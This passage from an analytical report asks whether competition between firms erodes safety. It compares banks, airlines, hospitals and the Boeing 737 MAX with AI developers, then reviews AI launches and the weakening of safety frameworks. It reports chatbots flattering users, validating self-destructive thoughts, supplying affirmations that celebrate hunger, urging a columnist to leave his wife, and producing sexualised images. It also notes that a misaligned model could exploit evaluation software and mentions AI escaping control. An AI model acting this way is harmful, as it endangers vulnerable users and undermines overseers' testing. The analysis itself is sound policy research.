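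Both mechanisms could operate at once. Lower interest rates mean fewer defaults, but they also reduce what the bank earns on good loans, which it needs to cover losses on bad ones. David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo showed in 2010 that competition can therefore make a bank safer up to a point and riskier beyond it. Jimenez, Lopez and Saurina tested this on Spanish banks in *How does competition affect bank risk-taking?* (2013). Their results supported it when they measured market concentration, but fitted Keeley's view better when they measured banks' power over prices directly, though only for loans.

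The most convincing causal evidence comes from small American towns in the nineteenth century. Founding a national bank in a town with more than 6,000 inhabitants required twice as much capital as in a smaller one, and a town could cross that threshold when a new census came out. Existing banks in towns just above the threshold were therefore better protected from new rivals than those just below it, even though the rule applied only to new banks.

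Carlson, Correia and Luck (2018), in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, followed these banks for the ten years after each census. In the protected towns, existing banks expanded their lending 13 to 15 percentage points less and held more capital relative to their assets. Their failure rate was about 5 percentage points lower. That gap is larger than the overall failure rate of about 4 percent, and it may overstate the true effect.

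Banks reacted to the threat of rivals as well as to their arrival. The difference in lending also appeared in towns where the number of banks stayed the same throughout the decade, and it began soon after the census. Competition had benefits too, since places with easier entry had more credit and higher farm output.

These banks had no deposit insurance and no central bank to rescue them, so government guarantees can't explain the extra risk. *Once Upon a Time in the Banking Sector* (Liberty Street Economics, 2019) notes that their owners still shared the cost of failure with depositors and others.

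However, Havránek and Žigraiová (2015), in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found little relation, on average, between competition and stability. The results depended on how researchers defined competition and stability. The average may also be near zero because competition does harm in some markets and good in others, as the theory of Martinez-Miera and Repullo would predict.

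### Airlines after deregulation

Until 1978, the US government decided which routes airlines could fly and what they could charge. After Congress removed these controls, new airlines entered and fares fell. The fatal accident rate continued its long decline, although critics had feared that airlines would spend less on maintenance.

Deregulation applied to prices and routes, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to certify aircraft, license pilots and inspect maintenance. The decline shows that an industry can compete much harder on price without becoming more dangerous overall, but it doesn't prove that competition made flying safer, because aircraft and cockpit warning systems were also improving. Cheaper tickets probably also saved some lives by attracting travellers who would otherwise have driven.

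Financial pressure may still make airlines less safe. The economist Nancy Rose studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and reported in 1990 that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, particularly among the smaller carriers. If competition reduces profits, it could increase risk at the weakest companies even while the industry's average safety improves. Her study doesn't prove that low profits caused the accidents, because a badly managed airline may be both unprofitable and unsafe.

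The risk of losing passengers seems to have restrained airlines less than one might expect. In 1988, Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found that a serious crash cost an airline's shareholders much less than it cost society. Before deregulation, a crash had little or no effect on how many people then flew with the airline, though they found weak evidence that passengers reacted more strongly after deregulation.

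The airline ValuJet began flying in 1993 and grew very quickly by selling cheap tickets. In 1996, one of its planes caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. Federal investigators blamed the maintenance contractor that improperly packed oxygen generators, ValuJet's poor supervision of the contractor, and the FAA, which had not required fire protection in that type of cargo hold. The FAA grounded ValuJet for months after the crash, and the company later took the name of a smaller airline it merged with.

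### Hospitals that can't compete on price

Hospitals are a useful comparison with New York's garages because governments often fix their prices too, but patients generally want good treatment.

Under the first of England's two rule changes, in the 1990s, hospitals competed for contracts from local health authorities and could negotiate prices. Carol Propper and her colleagues found that hospitals in more competitive areas shortened their waiting times but had more deaths among heart attack patients. Buyers could easily see waiting times but had very little information about death rates, so hospitals had a reason to shorten waits at the expense of patient survival.

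From 2006, patients in England could choose among several hospitals, the government fixed the price of each treatment, and more information about quality became public. Research teams led by Zack Cooper and Martin Gaynor each found that heart attack deaths then fell more in areas where hospitals had more competitors. Gaynor's team found no increase in costs.

Critics objected that an ambulance usually takes a heart attack patient to a nearby hospital, so patient choice could hardly have caused the improvement. The researchers replied that heart attack deaths reflect how well a whole hospital is run, and that managers who want to attract other patients will improve the whole hospital. This is plausible, but it makes studies of patients who did choose especially important. Giuseppe Moscelli, Hugh Gravelle and Luigi Siciliani studied planned operations after the same reform and found that hospitals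 with more rivals reduced the quality of hip and knee replacements. They suggest this was because hospitals lost money on these operations at the fixed price.

American results are also mixed. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan studied elderly heart attack patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme, which pays hospitals set fees. By 1991, patients in the least competitive areas were about 1.5 percentage points more likely to die within a year than those in the most competitive areas. But in Los Angeles County, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Robert Town found that competition for Medicare patients was associated with more deaths, while competition for patients with certain private insurance plans was associated with fewer.

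Differences in profit per patient could explain why some of these findings conflict. When prices are fixed, hospitals have a reason to compete on quality only if the price is high enough for them to profit from extra patients. A hospital that earns $1,000 from each extra patient can gain by improving its care to attract more, but one that loses $1,000 on each would only increase its losses.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

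Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two, and Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual.

Boeing developed the MAX in response to the A320neo, which Airbus launched in December 2010 and which used much less fuel than older planes. In July 2011, American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, agreed to order hundreds of Airbus planes. Boeing soon dropped the idea of designing a completely new aircraft and decided to put larger engines on the 737, whose basic design dated from the 1960s. MCAS compensated for the way these engines changed the plane's handling.

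After an 18-month investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX, the Democratic majority staff of a US House of Representatives committee reported in September 2020 that tremendous financial pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. This gave Boeing a reason to play down MCAS, the plane's new flight-control software, since regulators might have required the training if they had understood how powerful it was.

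The House staff also blamed mistaken assumptions about how quickly pilots would react, concealment by Boeing, and weak oversight by the FAA, which had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. Indonesian investigators identified nine contributing factors in the first crash, including a badly calibrated replacement sensor, poor records of earlier faults on the same plane, and the crew's difficulty in handling the emergency.

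The 737 MAX case shows that pressure from a rival can contribute to a disaster even at a company with an excellent reputation and much to lose, but it can't show how much the pressure mattered. Airbus was competing just as intensely with Boeing, and nothing similar happened to the A320neo. Without Airbus, Boeing might have taken more time over the MAX, or might never have bothered to improve the 737.

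### How AI compares

Differences in who suffers, what customers can see and who checks explain much of the variation among these industries.

| Industry | Who suffers most | What customers can judge | Outside check | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions testing | People who breathe the air | Whether the car passed | State audits | Slightly more cheating |
| Credit ratings | Investors | Accuracy, often years later | Limited in the period studied | Worse ratings in some studies, no effect in others |
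| Banks | Depositors, taxpayers and owners | Very little | Bank examiners | Little on average, but more failures in the small towns |
| Airlines | Passengers and crew | Crashes | Strict safety rules | No visible overall harm |
| Hospitals | Patients | Waiting times, and death rates if published | Varies | Fewer heart attack deaths in several studies, worse results for some operations |

AI developers are in a similar position to the New York garages when users want something that could harm other people. A customer who wants help with a cyberattack prefers a lenient model, just as a driver prefers a lenient mechanic. New developers with few customers may be the most tempted to offer one. The garage evidence fits Shleifer's argument that competition spreads profitable misconduct, but it also suggests that making tests harder to manipulate can help even if the number of companies stays the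 same.

Credit ratings are the closest comparison for safety testing. If a developer chooses and pays the organisation that evaluates its models, evaluators may compete by giving favourable results. The danger is greatest for tests of rare disasters, because it may take years for anyone to discover that a test was too easy. Xia's findings suggest that an evaluator paid by customers or insurers could make evaluators paid by developers more careful, even if its own tests were no better.

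Keeley's argument about banks implies that a developer worth $1.5 trillion should be cautious because it has so much to lose. But its shareholders, like a bank's owners, can pass the largest losses on to other people. The value of a bank charter also comes from staying in business, while much of an AI company's value may depend on getting ahead of its competitors. Investors who expect it to win may therefore reward risks that would worry a bank's owners.

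Airlines resemble AI developers most closely when AI agents visibly harm paying clients. But airlines face more outside supervision, since AI developers still test their models largely under voluntary policies. Robotaxis are closer to airlines because regulators can take them off the road. The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on a company's own staff to check its work, even when a regulator is formally in charge.

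AI developers may improve the benchmark scores that buyers compare and neglect dangers that nobody publishes data on, much as English hospitals focused on waiting times in the 1990s. More competition might also lead a developer that loses money on free users to let quality fall, as hospitals did with hip and knee replacements.

None of these industries involved a race for one prize. Garages, banks and hospitals shared their customers with rivals for decades, and Boeing kept selling the 737 after Airbus overtook it. A single company's mistake also could not destroy all the others at once. Bank panics come closest, since they can spread from one bank to many, but some banks survive and governments can rebuild the system. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX in the United States for 20 months while Boeing corrected it, and airlines could fly other planes.

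## Did competition cause harmful AI products?

AI has no equivalent of New York's thousands of garages, so the evidence about AI developers comes from a few well-known cases. Each involved rivals and a product that went wrong, but competition was a cause only if a manager chose a riskier course because of a rival and that choice contributed to the harm.

Most of the evidence comes from employees who talked to reporters, from people suing the companies, and from the companies' own explanations. Courts have added little so far, because their rulings mostly decide whether a lawsuit may continue, not who was at fault.

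### Bing and Bard

Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, on February 7, 2023, ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Bing chatbot ran on an OpenAI model and soon produced some alarming messages. In one long conversation, it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

The evidence of rivalry is unusually direct. Microsoft's Satya Nadella told the launch audience that a race was starting that day, and he later boasted of making Google "dance." In April 2023, The New York Times reported that another Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace, had warned colleagues in an email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that point about things they could fix later. He thought the first company to release such a product would win in the long run.

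The messages upset some users, but the harm was slight, and nobody documented an injury. On February 17, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges, explaining that very long sessions confused the model.

Without a dominant rival, Microsoft would have had less reason to hurry. It had only a few percent of the search market and told investors that each extra percentage point was worth $2 billion a year in advertising. Google, which already had most of that market, had announced a similar chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but kept it from the general public, partly because of worries about safety and reputation. After ChatGPT appeared, Google told staff that it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take, according to The New York Times. It opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, although employees who tested it had called it "a pathological liar", as Bloomberg later reported.

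Google's change of course is the best evidence in these cases that a rival made a company less cautious, because we can compare the same company before and after ChatGPT's release. But ChatGPT also showed that the public would tolerate a chatbot's mistakes, so Google may have decided that its reputation was at less risk than it had feared.

Investors' reaction was ambiguous too. Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value on February 8, 2023, after an advertisement for Bard contained a factual error. Investors may have been punishing carelessness, which would encourage managers to take more care, or they may have feared that Google was falling behind, which would encourage managers to release products faster.

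### GPT-4o's launch and the Raine case

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. One employee told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process." Another, who worked on the tests, called them compressed but sufficient, and OpenAI denied cutting corners. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the tests took nine days and that executives had wanted to get ahead of Google.

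Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility and blames his "misuse" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, which lists the case among many the company faces in late 2026. The Raines also allege that Sam Altman moved the launch forward to beat Google, cutting months of planned testing to a week. This last allegation partly repeats the newspaper reports, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

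Even if OpenAI did rush the tests, the link to Adam Raine's death is uncertain. The hurried tests mainly covered risks such as the model helping with weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. It did check answers about suicide, but a few more weeks of such checks might not have revealed what would happen over months of conversation with a troubled teenager. OpenAI had also released several major updates to GPT-4o's personality since the launch, so the model he used differed somewhat from the one staff had tested in May 2024.

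Without rivals, OpenAI would have had no reason to launch GPT-4o on the eve of Google's conference. But competition didn't determine every decision. In June 2024, OpenAI postponed GPT-4o's new voice feature by a month, partly to make it better at refusing certain content, even though Google was no further behind than before.

### Shorter tests and late documents

Later reports suggest that other launches were hurried too. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers to check new models from months to days. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well.

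Developers usually describe their safety tests in a document called a system card or model card. They published some of these documents well after releasing the product.

| Model | Release | Reported testing time | Safety document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Six months | Same day |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | Seven to nine days for the main risk tests | 12 weeks later |
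| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | Not public | 3 weeks later |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | Under a week for some testers, three weeks for METR | Same day |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | Not public | 6 weeks later |

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, cautioned that it had tested o3 in "a relatively short time". Google explained that Gemini 2.5 Pro was still experimental when it first released the model, although anyone could use it.

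The figures aren't directly comparable, because the six months for GPT-4 covers all the testing before its release, while the nine days for GPT-4o covers one set of tests. A late document is also weaker evidence than a short test, because a company may have tested a model properly and been slow to write up the results. Until the document came out, though, customers had no way to compare the model's safety with a rival's.

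Careful developers also run short of time. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that staff had used the model "under time pressure" to fix faults in the software evaluating it. Anthropic noted that a misaligned model could exploit such an arrangement. It didn't attribute the pressure to competitors, but a company with no rivals would have found it easier to take more time.

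### Competition for attention

In a race to release first, as with the launches of Bing and GPT-4o, developers are tempted to test less. They also compete over how long people use a product after its release, which tempts them to make it more flattering, more intimate or less likely to refuse requests.

This second kind of competition never ends. If a chatbot loses an extra 1 percent of its users every month to a more flattering rival, after a year it will have about 11 percent fewer than it otherwise would. Delaying a launch doesn't relieve that pressure, and extra testing may make matters worse if the tests measure what users like. A monopolist would also want people to stay longer, particularly if it sold advertising, but competition adds the risk that a user who feels bored or rebuffed will switch to a rival.

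### The update that flattered people

OpenAI's clearest admission concerns an update to GPT-4o that it finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The update praised users excessively and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. In an example from *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it supplied them.

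OpenAI traced the fault to training in which the model receives scores for its answers and learns to give more of the kind that score well. The update added a new source of scores, users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People tend to click thumbs-up on answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting flattery. The effect resembles what El and Zou found when they trained models to please an audience.

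The new version did well on standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for flattery, so managers had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable results. They went with the results, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

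OpenAI did not blame competitors in either of its explanations. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that internal tests had shown users were more likely to return daily to the flattering version, which suggests managers were paying attention to retention. The newspaper also obtained an October 2025 message in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". An accompanying memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. In December, according to The Wall Street Journal, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the same general kind of data that had caused problems in April.

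These messages show that OpenAI later reacted to rivals by pursuing attention, but not that it was doing so in April. A monopolist could easily have made the same mistake, but it would have lost little by delaying the update until the experts were happy.

### Companion chatbots and children

Character.AI's chatbots, which played fictional or historical characters, became very popular with teenagers. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left Google in 2021 after the company declined to release a chatbot they had built. Shazeer later said that large companies faced too much "brand risk" to launch anything fun. This suggests that the founders' own beliefs mattered more than any particular competitor. It also fits Keeley's argument about banks, because a company with no established business had less to lose than Google.

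Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. She alleged that the company neither alerted her nor offered him help when he expressed suicidal thoughts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets* (2026). Harrison Dupré (2026) recalls in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that, soon after Garcia sued, reporters found chatbots devoted to suicide on the site, one of which discouraged them from calling a real helpline. At the time, Character.AI was telling the public that the platform was safe for users aged 13 and over.

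The company first argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbots' messages. A federal judge declined to dismiss the case on that ground in May 2025, and in November Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Character.AI and Google settled with several families in early 2026, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, so no court decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths. Kentucky and Pennsylvania have also sued the company.

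Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and a buyer won the platform at auction in early December with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Sources differ on whether the market was punishing the company for carelessness. The Israeli news site ynet, in *הבטיחה לשנות את העולם, הסתבכה עם צעירים שהתאבדו*, calls the collapse a direct result of legal and reputational trouble. But Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that by the company's own account the business was unsustainable even without the lawsuits.

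Character.AI's finances support Koebler. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million, according to figures that Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) takes from his reporting. Lawsuits worsened its finances and may also have deterred investors who would otherwise have covered the losses, as investors do for larger developers.

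The case of Meta is better evidence that rivalry affects companion products. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Mark Zuckerberg had pressed managers to loosen restrictions on the company's chatbots. Employees recalled him saying that he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and wouldn't miss out on this. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards. In August 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal rulebook that allowed the chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

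*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, with claims similar to those Meta had recently settled over teenagers' use of social media. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes a suit over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib, in which the lawyers allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to maximise engagement. These are allegations, and even if OpenAI did design ChatGPT that way, competition may not have been the reason.

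### Grok and the sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk has said he knows of no naked images of minors. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a separate count of about 6,700 sexualised or undressing images an hour over one day.

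The fullest account of xAI's decisions is *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. They spoke to more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and obtained internal documents. They report that Musk promoted a measure called "user active seconds", which tracks how long people talk to Grok. xAI instructed one of its companion chatbots, Ani, to expect users' "undivided adoration" and to act jealous. X's safety staff repeatedly warned managers that the image tools could produce illegal pictures of children or celebrities. xAI's own safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams.

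Siddiqui and colleagues also write that Grok's low position in Apple's app rankings, far below ChatGPT, bothered Musk. This makes rivalry a plausible motive and fits the theory that a developer far behind the leaders has little to lose by taking risks.

The scandal may even have increased use of Grok and X at first. Downloads of Grok between January 1 and 19 were 72 percent higher than in the same part of December, and the app rose into Apple's top ten. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced on January 6 that engagement on the network had just reached a record high, according to a press article in the hearing records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). But Bier didn't mention the images, and American forces had captured Venezuela's president on January 3, which would have drawn people to X anyway.

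xAI's rivals faced the same market and mostly placed strict limits on editing pictures of real people. Competition therefore can't explain Grok by itself. Musk founded xAI partly to oppose what he considered "woke" AI, and he marketed Grok as edgy from the beginning. A Musk company with no competitors might well have built a vulgar chatbot. It would have had less reason to measure every second that people spent with it.

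Investigators have been slow to reach conclusions. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had finished gathering evidence about X by October 2026 but had not decided whether the company broke the law. The European Commission's investigation was still open on December 3, when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) pointed out that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. In the United States, a federal judge ruled in September that women whom Grok had depicted in sexual situations could go ahead with a proposed class action in California, according to *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* (Konnath, 2026).

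Before listing its shares, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, set aside more than $500 million for possible losses from lawsuits, some of them about Grok, according to OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026). The company kept Grok's "Spicy" image mode and named it as a risk to investors, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*.

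### Error, belief and weak law

Error best explains the flattering update and some of Bing's behaviour, since neither company wanted the result and both reversed course quickly. Competitive pressure could still have contributed, and OpenAI's managers released the update despite a warning. Error explains much less of what happened at xAI and Character.AI, which kept offering risky features long after receiving complaints.

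Founders' beliefs explain why companies in the same market behaved so differently. But the effect of those beliefs is hard to separate from the effect of competition, because an unusual founder may choose a risky product to stand out from larger rivals. xAI did this with Grok's personality, and Character.AI did it by offering what Google wouldn't.

Weak law helps to explain every case, but it isn't really an alternative explanation to competition, because the law determines which ways of winning customers are available to companies. Ofcom, for example, could not investigate images made in the separate Grok app because British law didn't fully cover chatbots.

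Rivalry very probably hastened the release of Bing and Bard, and it probably determined GPT-4o's launch date. It plausibly contributed at Meta and xAI, but the evidence that it did so is thin for Character.AI and for the flattering update. The evidence of harm tends to be weaker where the evidence of competition's influence is stronger. Bing's launch did little damage, while the most serious allegations concern products whose designers may have sought users' attention even without a competitor.

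### Who forced a correction

Companies changed course in all these cases, but at very different speeds.

| Product | Main source of pressure | Time until a major restriction or reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | Users | 3 days after its full release |
| Bing chatbot | Users and the press | 10 days after launch |
| Grok's images on X | Public anger, the press and regulators | About 2 weeks after the surge began |
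| Character.AI's chats with minors | Lawsuits and regulators | 13 months after Garcia sued |

Developers corrected faults fastest when millions of people could see them. Character.AI took longest because the harm happened in private conversations and affected a small share of users who were poorly placed to complain.

The two-week figure for Grok also understates how long the problem lasted. A complaint about undressing requests had drawn more than 27 million views on X the previous June, seven months before the company acted. The restrictions X announced on January 14 covered only places where such images were illegal, according to PBS's *EU investigates Musk's AI chatbot Grok over sexual deepfakes*. Reuters later found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when told that they hadn't consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling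 of illegal content*. Talks with Ofcom did lead to further changes without a ruling. The company stopped people in Britain from making pornographic images with the Grok app and from having sexually explicit conversations with Ani.

Customers don't always push companies towards safety. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a friend, and within days the company gave paying customers the old model back. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, had died the day before. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a plan for her to stop taking her medication, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI has not yet answered their claims in court. If the claims are true, customers' attachment to GPT-4o kept a dangerous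 product on sale for six more months.

### Records that would show the cause

Plaintiffs and regulators can demand internal documents, and a few kinds would reveal much more than another interview with a former employee. Launch calendars and every dated version of the test plan would best show whether a company rushed a release to beat a rival. If managers shortened the plan the day after they learned of a rival's launch, and gave that launch as the reason, the influence of competition would be hard to dispute. Investigators could also compare records of tests that staff proposed but never ran with later incident reports, to see whether those tests could have found the faults behind the incidents.

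To determine whether competition for attention led to a harmful product, investigators would need the results of user trials that compared safer and riskier versions, and the messages in which managers chose between them. A manager who accepted a riskier version because users were leaving for a competitor was responding to rivalry, whereas one who wanted to sell more advertising might have accepted it without any competitor.

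Safety teams' requests for staff, the replies they received, and the minutes of meetings where companies approved a launch despite objections would help with both. The same records for delayed launches, such as GPT-4o's voice feature, would also help, because they would show what persuades a company to wait when its rivals are close.

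## Do safety commitments survive pressure from rivals?

Between 2023 and 2026, several developers weakened the promises in their safety frameworks. In 2026, some of the same companies also withheld models or stopped training for weeks.

### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before OpenAI or Google DeepMind had anything similar. Like most later frameworks, it required stricter safeguards once a model became dangerous enough. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

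This promise affected what the company did. In May 2025, Anthropic wasn't sure whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. That same month, it relaxed the accompanying security standard, which no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that theft by a few employees added little to this risk. That may be right, but a company that writes its own rules can find a reason to relax one just before it applies.

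Anthropic replaced its entire safety policy on February 24, 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates measures the company plans to take whatever its rivals do from stricter ones it recommends for the entire industry. Anthropic wrote of the stricter measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic gave several reasons. In the policy itself, it described a collective action problem in which a developer that paused while others carried on with weak protections would let the least careful companies set the pace and would lose its own ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) added that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might be unable to implement the later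 safeguards. It cited a RAND report's judgment that protecting a model against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

Only some of these reasons are about rivals, but competition makes all of them more pressing. A company with no competitors could wait if a test was unclear or a security standard was impossible to meet.

The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could dramatically speed up AI research.

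| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as its lead lasts |
| Every close rival has strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and to delay if necessary |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
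| A close rival has weak safety measures | No specific promise |

The last row isn't in Anthropic's list, but it follows from the other three. It is also when a developer has the most reason to hurry. In terms of Allan Dafoe's slope, Anthropic has promised to be careful where extra speed would gain it least. Since April 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has also stated that the company may pause in other cases. In the July version, the company wrote that it "would strongly consider" doing so.

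Anthropic also added new duties. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely by comparing its models with other companies', its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, defends the change by arguing that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as quoted in Brittney Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to that pressure. But if admitting that a model is dangerous means stopping work while rivals continue, the people who run the tests have a reason not to find the danger. A weaker promise may therefore lead to more honest assessments, but the company is no longer obliged to stop if it finds that a model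 is dangerous.

### Clauses that refer to rivals

Ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) so that it may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. In its announcement, OpenAI listed four conditions: it would first rigorously confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause as soon as it appeared.

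The GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the frameworks that 13 organisations had published by October 2025. At least six of the companies indicated that they consider marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what competitors' models already cause.

| Company | First included | What the company may take into account |
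|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | Whether a rival is passing a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Whether other developers adopt similar protections |
| Meta | February 2025 | Whether its model would "uniquely enable" an attack |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | What its model adds to available tools, including open models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | What its model adds to public research and existing tools |
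| OpenAI | April 2025 | Whether a rival has a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed an exception to its safety commitments only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and required the company to consult governments first. A year later, the exception was much broader. The company needed only to judge that a rival's conduct posed a serious risk and that Anthropic would add little to it.

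Comparing a model with what already exists is often sensible. If a terrorist can download a model that explains how to make a weapon, blocking the same explanation elsewhere may achieve little. But Williams and colleagues argue that a company can use this reasoning credibly only if it establishes that the rival's model is as capable as the company thinks, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk.

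The first two are difficult because developers struggle to measure even their own models, as Anthropic did with Opus 4, and because rivals keep many of their safeguards secret. A company that wants to cut costs may also be inclined to think poorly of a competitor's precautions.

Whether a developer raises the total risk by lowering a safeguard to match a rival's depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, the total stays the same only if criminals know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing by using both models together. Williams and colleagues doubt that these conditions usually hold. For accidents, such as a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user, the harm grows with the number of people who use an unsafe product, so a second careless company adds to it. Two AI systems that each have a 1 percent chance of escaping their developers' control pose roughly twice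 the danger of one.

### How the standard can drift

Total risk can grow even when companies' comparisons are accurate. Suppose a rule lets each release add up to 10 percent to the risk already present. If the first release raises the risk from 100 to 110, the next may add 11, bringing it to 121. After ten releases that each add the full 10 percent, the risk is about 2.6 times the original level (1.1¹⁰). If six companies each release four such models, it reaches almost ten times the original level, although every company has kept to the rule.

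The total grows because the baseline moves. If every company had to keep the total within 10 percent of the original 100, it could never exceed 110, however many models they released. Better defences, such as faster repairs to vulnerable software, could lower the risk between releases. The real figures are unknown, and nobody can measure catastrophic risk to within 10 percent, which makes it easier to describe each increase as small.

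OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival prevents the simplest kind of spiral, in which companies take turns undercutting each other's safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90 percent of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 60 percent. OpenAI could go down to 61 percent, but the rival couldn't use that to justify going below 60 if it followed the same rule. The least careful company would still determine how far the others could lower their safeguards, much as in Polborn's model.

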